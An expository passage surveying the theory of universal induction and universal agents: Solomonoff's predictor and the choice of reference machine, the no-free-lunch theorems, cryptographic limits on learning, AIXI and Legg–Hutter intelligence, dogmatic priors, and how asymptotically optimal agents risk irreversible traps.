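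Solomonoff's predictor detects every computable pattern, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. The recipe for a defeating sequence fails because it requires calculating the predictor's probabilities, which nobody can do. Brute-force search meets the same obstacle. A short program that has printed 0, 1, 0, 1 and then run for a year without printing a fifth bit might print a 1 tomorrow, which would count against alternation, or it might run forever without printing another bit.

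We can approximate the predictor by running more and more programs for longer and longer. The estimate of M(x) never falls, because we only find more programs that print x. But a prediction is one such estimate divided by another, and that ratio can rise or fall, so we never know how close it is to the true value. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the method has to stop somewhere. Nobody can follow a stopping rule that isn't computable, and a computable rule makes the resulting predictor computable, so some computable sequence defeats it.

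### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the computer that runs it, called the reference machine. Switching machines adds at most a constant to that length, the size of a program that translates from one machine to the other. The theorem holds for every machine that can run all programs, but with a real data set the constant can matter more than the data.

A machine can be designed to make the predictor learn a simple pattern slowly. If the first bit of a program is 0, this machine copies the rest of the program to its output. If the program begins with 10,000 ones, the machine runs whatever follows as an ordinary program. Otherwise it prints nothing. The machine can run every program, so Solomonoff's theorem applies to it. But half of the starting weight goes to the copying programs, which together behave like a fair coin, while the five-bit alternating program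 now needs 10,005 bits. Each new bit of an alternating sequence halves the weight of the copying programs that still match it, so the alternating program takes about 10,000 bits to catch up. Until then, the predictor gives 0 and 1 nearly equal chances.

With a data set of 1,000 bits, this predictor therefore never does noticeably better than chance on a pattern that a more ordinary machine would learn almost at once. The theorem permits this because the limit on total squared error rises from 1.7 to about 3,470, and 1,000 predictions could not reach that limit even if every one were completely wrong, since no single squared error can exceed one. Ten thousand bits is only 1,250 characters, which would be short for a translator between two real programming languages. Real languages would usually differ by much less than that on something as simple as alternation, but the theory does not require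 anyone to choose a real language.

A machine can also favour the wrong pattern. Neth compares a program that prints zeros for ever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones. The first program is shorter in Python, but the second is shorter on a machine that has "ten zeros, then ones" as a basic instruction. After ten zeros, a predictor that uses Python would predict another zero, while a predictor that uses the other machine would predict a one. Nelson Goodman had raised the same difficulty in the 1950s with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every emerald anyone has seen is both green and grue, and "green" is the simpler word only in a language where it is a basic term.

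Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any string, however complex, there is a machine on which its complexity is a single bit. They regard such machines as a philosophical nuisance, because someone would have to build the string into the machine on purpose. They propose counting a machine as natural if a short program can translate its language into that of an agreed reference machine. They admit that nobody has agreed on a reference machine, and that choosing the most natural one would be circular.

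Their better defence is that the machine matters only when the data are short. If we put everything a learner has already observed in front of the new data, the combined string is very long. A million characters of text contain eight million bits, so a constant of 10,000 bits is small by comparison. This is a reasonable answer for a learner with a long history that bears on the new problem, but much of the learner's success then comes from its earlier experience of the same world. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make a related proposal to measure program length relative to the information a learner already has.

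Sterkenburg has a more basic objection to the link with simplicity. Any predictor's probabilities can serve as a code, so every predictor favours what is simple in some language. The proof that Solomonoff's predictor converges also doesn't depend on simplicity. It requires only that every computable source has some weight, which other ways of assigning the weights would also ensure. The weights do affect how soon the predictor converges, since the limit on total error is lower for a source with more weight. But giving some sources more weight means expecting some environments more than others, and the theorem provides no basis for choosing which.

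### Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide real learners

Solomonoff still thought his method was useful as a "gold standard" for practical systems to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect chess. A computer that searched every line of play to the end would never make a mistake. No computer can do this, but the chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with a partial search.

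Neth argues that this defence conflicts with the usual answer to the problem of reference machines, which is that different machines' predictions almost surely converge as data accumulate. Those predictions are uncomputable, so defenders offer computable approximations, but the approximations need not converge. By Putnam's argument, each approximation assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and this sequence can differ from one approximation to another. Laplace's rule and a predictor that also checks for alternation, for example, would disagree for ever about the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. One could accept only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but that would mean assuming more about the world than computability, which the method was meant to avoid.

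A defender might say that the learner really believes the uncomputable probabilities and uses the approximation only to report them. Neth doubts that any physical system could have such beliefs, since everything it does is done by some computable process.

Sterkenburg adds that "approximate the ideal" is nearly empty advice, because every computable predictor counts as an approximation given a suitable machine and limit on running time. In chess, by contrast, the rules determine perfect play, so a program's moves can be judged against a fixed standard.

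Context tree weighting, one of the practical approximations that Rathmanner and Hutter recommend, mixes all the rules that predict the next bit from the last few bits, up to a fixed number. The number of rules is enormous, but an efficient algorithm computes the exact mixture. The method would quickly learn a sequence of alternating 0s and 1s, because each bit depends on the one before. But if it looks back only 20 bits and the data repeat a hundred zeros followed by a 1, it can never learn when the 1 is due, because after 20 zeros the bits it uses are the same at every remaining position in the run. The limit of 20 is an assumption about the environment, and Sterkenburg advises designers to work out which such assumptions their learners make and which data they suit.

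## 1984 to 2005: proofs that no learner suits every problem

Putnam's proof gives one computable sequence on which a given predictor fails, but the predictor might still succeed almost everywhere else. In the 1990s two researchers counted successes and failures over all possible problems and found that they balance for every learner. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner that does better than chance in some learning situations must do worse than chance by an equal amount in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, found that for any two learning algorithms, A and B, there are "as many" problems on which A makes fewer errors as problems on which B does. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, report that Wolpert credits the name "no free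 lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. Chollet cited the no-free-lunch theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist.

### Counting the possible answers

Suppose a drug comes in four doses, numbered 1 to 4, and each dose is labelled 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. There are 16 ways to label the four doses. A learner sees three of the labels and has to predict the missing one. Whichever three it sees, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit them, and these differ only in the missing label. If doses 1, 2 and 4 are labelled 0, 1 and 1, for example, the full labelling is either 0101 or 0111, so either prediction for dose 3 is right for one labelling and wrong for the other. The same is true for all eight combinations of labels the learner might see, so every learner is right on eight labellings and wrong on eight.

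More data does not change this. Ebtekar and colleagues show that with n inputs and k possible labels, k^(n−m) labellings fit any m observations. Each possible label for a given unseen input appears in k^(n−m−1) of them, or one in k. If there are two possible labels and a million inputs, someone who has seen 999,999 labels still has two labellings left, which disagree about the last input.

The balance applies to every level of success as well as to the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald imagine someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty, using only the results of earlier days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for guessing. Every rule, whether it predicts that today will be like yesterday or unlike it, gets all three days right in one history, two days right in three histories, one day right in three, and none right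 in one.

The theorem counts errors only on inputs the learner has not seen, because a learner could otherwise do better by remembering the labels it was shown. It also counts every error equally, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that it need not hold for other ways of scoring. It fails for log loss, for example. Averaged over all labellings, each unseen label is like the toss of a fair coin, and a forecast of 0.8 has a higher average loss on such a toss than a forecast of 0.5, so the best learner always forecasts 0.5.

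### What an assumption buys

Now suppose that if one dose works, every higher dose works too. Then the labels can never fall from 1 to 0, which leaves five labellings: 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 and 1111. If the learner sees the same three labels as before, 0, 1 and 1 at doses 1, 2 and 4, it can now infer that dose 3 has the label 1, because dose 2 works. It can make this inference because it excluded 0101 before seeing any labels.

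This assumption doesn't always determine the answer. Labels of 0, 0 and 1 at the same three doses fit both 0001 and 0011, so the learner still has to guess between them. It is right on four of the five labellings that follow the rule. The theorem implies that every learner is right on eight of the 16 labellings, so this one is right on only four of the eleven that break the rule, or about 36%.

The benefit of this assumption grows quickly with the number of inputs. A thousand doses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, but in only 1,001 of them does the label never fall as the dose rises. If the learner can choose which doses to test, it can start in the middle and halve the remaining range each time, and after ten tests it will know all thousand labels. Without the assumption, it could infer nothing about the other 990 labels from ten tests.

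The learner also has to assume the right small set of labellings. If we flip the label of dose 3 in each of our five, we get 0010, 0011, 0001, 0101 and 1101. This set is just as small, and a learner that assumes it will also be right four times out of five when the assumption is true. But given labels of 0, 1 and 1 at doses 1, 2 and 4, it will predict 0 for dose 3, where the first learner predicted 1. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point with polynomials. Statistical theory gives us a reason to choose from a small set of rules, since a rule from a small set is less likely to fit the data by accident, but we need other knowledge to judge which small set contains the truth. Here we use what we know about drugs to prefer the labellings that never fall.

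### The theorem for search

In a search problem, the aim is to find a good input rather than to predict a label. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a finite set of inputs, each with a value. For example, the inputs could be delivery routes and the values their costs. A search algorithm evaluates one input at a time, using all earlier results to choose the next. The paper proves that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible assignment of values to inputs. This result ignores computing time and does not count repeat evaluations of the same input.

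Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

Here f runs over all possible assignments, Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of m values that algorithm a finds on f, and c is any way of scoring such a sequence. δ equals 1 if the score is k and 0 otherwise. The left side therefore counts the assignments on which algorithm a scores k, and the right side does the same for algorithm b.

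The theorem holds because, when all assignments are equally likely, the values already seen give no information about the value at any other point, so it makes no difference which new point an algorithm checks next. Someone who looks for the highest point by always walking uphill does no better on average than someone who always walks downhill. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of a thousand boxes, every order of opening them takes 500.5 tries on average to find it.

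Schumacher, Vose and Whitley later showed that all search algorithms perform equally on a smaller set of equally likely problems if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the values in any of its problems always gives a problem in the set. The four labellings with a single 1 (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001) meet this condition. The five labellings that never fall do not, because swapping doses 2 and 3 turns 0011 into 0101, so some searches do better than others on these five. Trying dose 4 first finds a working dose in one try if there is one, while starting at dose 1 and working upwards takes 2.5 tries on average over the four labellings that contain a 1.

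Few sets of problems are closed under permutation. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, four inputs with two possible labels give 65,535 non-empty sets of labellings, of which 31 are closed. With five inputs, 63 sets out of about 4.3 billion are closed. These figures matter less because real problems don't come in randomly chosen sets. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is that real problems usually have neighbouring points with similar values. If the highest value in a set of problems never occurs right next to the lowest, the set cannot be closed, because some shuffle would put them side by side.

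They also extend the condition to problems with unequal probabilities, where search algorithms perform equally only if any two problems that contain the same values in different places are equally likely. This condition does not carry over to prediction, because an environment can have a regularity that helps with prediction but not with search. Suppose that each dose works with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. No order of testing will find a failing dose sooner on average than any other, but a learner that always predicts that a dose will work is right 80% of the time.

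*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that when the inputs are real numbers, the theorem holds only in a few extreme cases, such as constant functions. This exception matters less than it appears to because, as Wolpert and Macready point out, a digital computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, often 32 or 64, so any problem it works on is finite.

### Averages and worst cases

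Textbooks often use the name "no free lunch" for a different theorem. The version in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) states that for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Goldblum and colleagues point out that this version assumes no distribution over tasks and measures accuracy on all the data, including examples the learner has seen.

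We can derive it from the same counting. Suppose a learner sees at most half of the inputs. Averaged over all labellings, it mislabels half of the unseen inputs, so its average error over all inputs is at least one quarter. Its errors cannot all be below their average, so on at least one labelling its error is a quarter or more. A learner that ignores the data and always outputs that labelling would make no errors on it.

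According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the mathematics supports only this weaker claim. Every fixed rule for getting from data to predictions must fail in some situations that another rule could handle, but it doesn't follow that all rules are equally good. They cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot showing that, in the cases he studied, for each computable predictor there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in further situations. Some predictors are therefore better than others, although none is best.

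The successful rival in the textbook proof has the answer written into its program. If the task is a patternless labelling of a million inputs, that answer takes up about a million bits, and nobody could write it down without already knowing the labels. The proof therefore doesn't show that a specialised learner someone could build would beat a general one. Ebtekar and colleagues propose comparing a learner only with methods that people could plausibly use. The theorem also doesn't contradict Solomonoff's guarantee, which limits the mixture's regret to the length of the rival's program, because a limit of about a million bits is too high to rule out failure on this task.

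### The dispute over equal weights

In *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) accepted Schaffer's proof but argued that it matters only in a uniformly random universe. Giving all labellings equal weight amounts to assuming that a fair coin toss decides the label of each unseen input, and no learner can predict a fair coin. They proposed weighting each labelling by the probability that it occurs. A learner's gains on some problems then cancel its losses on others only if those probabilities have certain symmetries, which they saw no reason to expect.

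Giving every possibility equal weight is a strong assumption, even though it can look like ignorance. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. Someone who began by treating all sequences of 100 tosses as equally likely still gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. Someone who began by treating all possible biases of the coin as equally likely gives it 100/101, by Laplace's rule. Both started from a uniform prior, one over sequences and the other over biases. Schurz (2023), in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, calls the prior over sequences "induction-hostile". Someone who holds this prior over infinite sequences is certain, before seeing any data, that the data will follow no computable pattern, as Schurz showed in an earlier paper that Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss.

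Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms are equivalent in practice, and he stressed this in his 1996 paper. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving other results, not as a belief about the world that he recommends. He argues that it isn't enough to reply that the world has structure, because structure can take many forms, and all algorithms again perform equally when averaged over all possible priors, including the non-uniform ones. He and Macready concluded that structure can justify an algorithm only if someone knows what the structure is and builds it into the algorithm.

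Wolpert's main example is cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. A researcher hides part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the one that best predicts the hidden part. Anti-cross-validation keeps the one that predicts it worst. Suppose the candidates are "always predict 0" and "always predict 1", and the first three doses all have the label 1. Cross-validation predicts 1 for the fourth dose and anti-cross-validation predicts 0. Each is right for one of the two remaining labellings, and over all 16 labellings they tie. He accepts that any scientist would prefer cross-validation, but says nobody has managed to state formally the assumption that justifies the preference.

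Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that averaging over all priors still assumes equal weights, only now for priors instead of problems, and that Wolpert has to justify that assumption too. I find it hard to see how he could justify it.

Equal weights at that level are no more neutral than equal weights over labellings. Still, the theorem implies that any proof that a learner will succeed must assume something about the problem.

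In 2005 Christophe Giraud-Carrier and Foster Provost distinguished two assumptions, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote. The "weak assumption of machine learning" is that the problems we meet are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. The strong assumption is that we know at least roughly how they are distributed. A summary of Provost's talk *Do you believe in induction?* describes the theorem as "the most complicated way we know of to say that a bias is required".

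Wolpert accepts the weak assumption but denies that it justifies any particular algorithm. Rathmanner and Hutter assume more than this when they say that Solomonoff's predictor needs only some structure in the environment, of whatever type. A world that nearly always produced the same patternless labelling of a million inputs would satisfy the weak assumption, because it would be far from uniform, but a preference for short programs would not help there. That preference is a definite prior, as Wolpert says of such work, though a very broad one that covers drug doses, biased coins and grammar.

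The theorem does not favour specialists over generalists either, because a specialist is also right half the time when averaged over all labellings. Algorithms with equal averages can still carry different risks. Wolpert and Macready point out that one algorithm might beat another by a wide margin on a few problems and lose by a little on many, so someone who mainly wants to avoid disasters could reasonably prefer it. Wolpert adds in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (2021) that the theorems do not apply to co-evolution, in which candidates improve by competing with each other.

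Sterkenburg and Grünwald's own solution is to treat many standard algorithms as procedures with two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. One such procedure is "choose the candidate that makes the fewest errors on the data", and a user can give it the five labellings that never fall, or a set of rules about oatmeal. Learning theory guarantees that, with enough data, this procedure will do nearly as well as the best candidate in a suitably limited set. It offers no such guarantee for choosing the candidate with the most errors. When MYCIN's builders took out its medical rules, the remaining program worked in much the same way. The assumptions still have to come from somewhere, and Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to a learner that tries to learn them from earlier problems.

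### Patterns that no feasible learner can find

The no free lunch theorems depend on labellings with no pattern, and they ignore computing time. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Leslie Valiant asked what a learner can achieve with limited computation. In his framework, a set of rules is learnable if some algorithm, given random labelled examples of any rule in the set, can with high probability produce a predictor that is rarely wrong. The algorithm's running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

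Also in 1984, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali presented *How to Construct Random Functions*, which describes short rules that no efficient learner can predict, provided a standard assumption of cryptography is true. Their construction uses a generator, a procedure that stretches a short random string into one twice as long that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose the secret key is 128 bits long. The generator turns it into 256 bits, which we split into a left half and a right half. To label an input, we read it one bit at a time. If the first bit is 0 we keep the left half, and if it is 1 we keep the right half. We then run the generator on the half we kept and use the next bit to choose again. The label is the first bit of the half we keep after reading the last bit of the input.

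With 128-bit inputs, this takes 128 steps per label. There are 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, so a complete table of the labels would be far too large to store anywhere. But a short program can reproduce the whole table from the key, so the table is extremely compressible.

The counting argument helps show why no efficient learner can predict the labels. Suppose a learner could study some labels and then predict new ones correctly 60% of the time. On a table filled in by coin tosses, the same learner would be right only half the time. Anyone could therefore distinguish the function from coin tosses by running the learner and checking its score. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali proved that if the generator is secure, no efficient test can do this, even one that chooses which inputs to look at.

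A learner with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility. Each label eliminates about half of the wrong keys, so after 150 labels the chance that any wrong key survives is about one in four million. The labels therefore contain enough information to identify the key, and Solomonoff's predictor would also learn the function after relatively few labels. But the machine that needed 40,000 years to try all 100-bit programs would need about 11 trillion years to try all 128-bit keys.

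Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. A proof would also settle the most famous open question in computer science, by showing that P does not equal NP. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows as keys get longer, but does not guarantee that 128 bits are enough. People trust keys of that length because cryptographers have failed to break ciphers such as AES, which protects much of the internet's traffic.

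Michael Kearns and Valiant showed in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (1989) that much simpler kinds of rule can be just as hard to learn. They used public-key ciphers such as RSA, with which anyone can encrypt a number but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Someone without the private key can make as many labelled examples as they like by encrypting numbers and labelling each encrypted number with the last bit of the original. If a learner could use these examples to predict the last bit of the original from a new encrypted number, even slightly better than chance, it would break the cipher.

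Kearns and Valiant then showed that fairly small logical formulas can do the decryption, if the input includes some numbers that anyone can calculate in advance. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner can learn all formulas of that size from random examples, whatever form its predictions take. They proved similar results for neural networks with a few layers of simple threshold units, and for finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that read their input one symbol at a time.

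How hard a rule is to learn also depends on what the learner can do. Dana Angluin had shown in 1987 that a learner can identify a finite automaton efficiently if it can choose which inputs to test and receives a counterexample whenever it proposes the wrong machine. Automata can be too hard to learn by observation alone. However, choosing which inputs to test does not help a learner with Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's functions.

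These results show that an environment can have compact structure and still be infeasible to learn. A function with a secret key fits Yudkowsky's description of a low-entropy environment, since a short program relates its future labels to its past ones, yet no learner with realistic resources could adapt to it. Every test in the example of the thousand doses brought the learner closer to the answer, but with a good cipher, a key that is correct in 127 places out of 128 predicts no better than a random guess, so a learner that has nearly found the key cannot tell. These are worst-case results, and they do not show that many natural environments, such as the weather, are this hard to learn, since the laws of nature were not chosen to conceal a key.

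## 2000 to 2021: universal agents and irreversible mistakes

A learner that fails to break a cipher still sees the next label, and Solomonoff's predictor still sees the next bit after a wrong prediction, because both only observe. Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, extended the predictor to an agent that acts, now known as AIXI. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), he argued that AIXI would behave optimally in any computable environment. In 2015 he co-wrote a paper showing that whether it does so depends on its prior, and that with a bad prior it can behave very badly.

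### How AIXI chooses an action

Decision theory already explained how to act in an environment whose rules are known. AIXI replaces the known rules with Solomonoff's mixture of programs, which now produce observations and rewards in response to the agent's actions. On each turn, AIXI calculates the expected future reward of each action, averaged over the programs that still fit what has happened. The calculation assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action on every later turn. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected reward, observes the result and repeats the calculation.

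The mixture is ξ = Σ w(ν) ν, where ν runs over all computable environments and w(ν) is the prior weight of ν. After a history h, AIXI takes the action a that maximises Q*(h, a), the expected future reward in ξ if the agent takes action a now and acts optimally afterwards. Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and plays ten rounds, and each correct press earns a reward of 0.1. Only three environments are possible: the left button is always correct, the right button is always correct, or the correct button alternates, starting with left. If we assign these environments complexities of 3, 3 and 5 bits, their weights are in the ratio 4 : 4 : 1. Left is correct in the first round in two of the environments, which have a combined probability of 5/9, so AIXI presses left. If it gets no reward, the right button must always be correct. If it gets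 a reward, the odds are 4 to 1 that left will be correct again, so it presses left a second time. A failure at that point would show that the correct button alternates. AIXI therefore makes at most one mistake in any of the three environments.

If the agent considers all programs instead of three, nobody can compute its choice, for the same reason that nobody can compute Solomonoff's predictions. Hutter also described a computable version, limited to programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per turn. Its computing time grows as t × 2ˡ, so even with programs of 100 bits it would need the 40,000-year search described earlier.

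### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter turned the same mixture into a definition of intelligence in 2007. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and μ ranges over all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, and V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment. "Universal" means covering every computable environment, and Hassabis would later distinguish it from "general".

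We can calculate the measure for two policies in the two-button game. One policy always presses left. The other starts with left, repeats a press that earned a reward, and switches buttons after a press that did not.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Always left | Stay or switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right always pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
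| Alternates, starting with left | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.141 | 0.241 |

The second policy scores higher because it adapts when the right button gives the reward. It does very badly when the reward alternates between buttons, since after the first round it is always one step behind, but that environment has little weight. AIXI would score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, for a weighted total of 0.266. No policy can score higher, because AIXI maximises the same weighted sum that defines the measure.

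Legg and Hutter use the measure to compare specialists with generalists. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is a fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing in the simpler ones. A program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation would score higher. They suspect that people might not score especially well either, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

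An environment's weight depends on its complexity, which can differ from its difficulty. A very complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. No one can calculate the measure exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports including a wide range of environments but objects that there is no justification for weighting them by Occam's razor.

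### Two doors

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back. In world A, the left door gives a reward of 1 on every later turn and the right door gives nothing. In world B, the doors are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in before it chooses. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

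An agent that goes left with probability p has an expected reward of p per turn in world A and 1 − p in world B. These add up to 1, so no policy has an expected reward above 1/2 in both worlds, and an agent that tosses a coin ends up with nothing half the time. More intelligence or computing power would not help, because the agent has to choose before it has any data. If it starts out believing that world A is nine times as likely as world B, it will go left, and in world B it will get nothing.

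Prediction in the same two worlds is easy. If someone else opened the left door, a predictor that started with even odds would lose one bit on the first reward and nothing after that. Acting would be easy too if the agent could come back. It would try the left door and, if it found nothing, spend the next turn going through the right door, losing a turn or two out of a thousand.

Putnam's proof relied on a sequence constructed to defeat a particular predictor, and the no free lunch theorems relied on labellings with no pattern. The example of the two doors uses neither, since a few lines of code describe each world completely. Both worlds are low-entropy environments in Yudkowsky's sense. An agent can therefore fail permanently in a very simple environment that a predictor would learn from a single observation.

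A weaker standard, Pareto optimality, requires only that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. AIXI meets this standard, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy does. For any policy and any proposed improvement, there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent follows the original policy where the two first differ, and 0 forever if it follows the improvement.

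### Priors that evidence cannot correct

In the two-door problem, the prior matters because the agent has only one chance. Leike and Hutter found that a bad prior can also determine what an agent does when it has endless chances to learn.

Suppose the left button pays 0.1 on every turn and the right button would pay 1. A badly chosen reference machine can keep AIXI pressing left indefinitely. The machine gives half of the prior weight to a "hell" environment, which behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent presses left, but pays nothing forever after one right press. The ordinary mixture gets a weight of 1/200, so the hell environment has a probability of about 99%. Pressing right is therefore worth at most 0.01, even if the right button would otherwise pay the maximum forever. Pressing left is worth about 0.1, so AIXI presses left. Both hypotheses predict the same results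 for every left press, so the agent's experience never changes their relative weights.

Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any computable policy and any threshold above zero, there is such a prior that makes AIXI follow the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more reward than the threshold. The threshold in the example is 0.01.

The machine does not have to be very strange. With a threshold of 0.01, it can run any program written for the ordinary machine with only seven extra bits. The machine that stopped Solomonoff's predictor from learning an alternating sequence added 10,000 bits to the relevant program, and the predictor would still have recovered eventually. Evidence corrects a predictor because every bit it observes tests all its hypotheses. AIXI also learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn about the actions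 it avoids.

In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI will follow it and do worse than random guessing. The problem disappears if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

Scores on the intelligence measure depend on the choice of machine. In the game with two buttons, suppose another machine assigns 3 bits to alternation and 5 bits to "right always pays", making alternation the simpler environment. The policy that always presses left now scores 0.188 and the policy that adapts scores 0.166, which reverses their order. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged that the order could change, but expected little effect on highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. Leike and Hutter show that for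 any version of AIXI, there is a machine under which it scores close to 0 and another policy scores close to 1. They also show that there is a machine under which doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, and nobody would choose one by accident. But like Rathmanner and Hutter, they have no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, a much weaker claim than Hutter made in 2000.

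AIXI-like agents can miss a better option even without an eccentric prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with two actions, which we can picture as levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives nothing until some unknown turn and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 that it will never give a reward. Each turn's reward counts 90% as much as the previous turn's. At the start, trying the second lever once is worth about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it on turn 100 and gets nothing, the odds become 102 to 1 that it will never give a reward. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never uses that lever again, even if it would start giving rewards on turn 150.

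### Agents that try everything

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. A standard called asymptotic optimality requires the agent to eventually do as well as anyone could from its current position, in every computable environment. The strong version requires its expected reward to converge to the best possible, while the weak version requires this only on average over time.

Cohen and colleagues review three agents that meet one of these standards. One uses Thompson sampling, picking an environment at random according to the current probabilities and acting for a while as though that environment were the real one. BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn more than a threshold that falls over time. Inq explores with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. All three would try the second lever again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)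 also recommends such exploration, for example by Thompson sampling, to remedy AIXI's dependence on its prior.

However, an agent in a trap counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from inside it. An agent that went through the wrong door would therefore meet the standard from then on. Cohen and colleagues proved that in any environment where the agent cannot get nearly maximal rewards for ever, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent is certain to be eventually destroyed or incapacitated. They proved a slightly weaker result for weakly asymptotically optimal agents.

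The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying every sequence of actions. Suppose it stopped trying some sequence after the tenth attempt, although it still had opportunities. A second computable environment matches the real one, except that the eleventh attempt leads to maximal reward for ever. The agent cannot tell which environment it is in, and in the second it would miss the maximal reward on every later turn. Since the standard requires success in every computable environment, the agent must make the eleventh attempt and, by the same argument, every later one.

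Now suppose that some sequence of actions has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it. The agent's chance of surviving 500 attempts is less than 1%, and if it keeps trying, its chance of surviving forever is zero. It can survive only if it eventually stops having opportunities to try the sequence. Cohen and colleagues call an agent without such opportunities incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities before it could no longer find a way to destroy itself.

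Cohen and colleagues write that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, so he could never be sure. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump. The theorem does not give a time by which the disaster must happen. It also does not apply to an agent whose prior excludes some computable environments from the start, but such an agent is no longer guaranteed to learn in every environment. Given the danger of exploring, Cohen and colleagues think it reasonable for AIXI to stop at some point.

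Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduced AIQI, an agent that has no model of its environment. Like many practical systems, it learns directly how much reward tends to follow each action. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can come as close to optimal as its designer likes, which is possible partly because it uses randomness. Lattimore and Hutter had shown in 2011 that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can be relied on in every computable environment to fall short of optimal by less than a quarter of the maximum reward.

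The proof assumes that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct account of its own future rewards. These depend on its future choices, which depend in turn on its hypotheses, so the assumption is hard to satisfy. (Kim and Lee satisfy it with a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device.)

AIQI also takes random actions at a fixed rate forever, which leaves it exposed to traps. If it has two buttons and presses one at random 10% of the time, it presses each button at least 5% of the time. It therefore has at least a one in 8,000 chance of making a fatal sequence of three presses at each opportunity, and after 37,000 opportunities it has almost certainly done so.

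### Conditions that restore a guarantee

An agent can be sure of learning to act well if it can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter cite Hutter's earlier proof for environments with a fixed set of states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other. If the agent also looks further ahead as it gets older, it will eventually learn to act well by maximising expected reward, even if it starts with a dogmatic prior. Engineers often create such conditions by training a system in a simulator that they can restart. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents do something similar when they try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child may break an arm while exploring, but not a neck.

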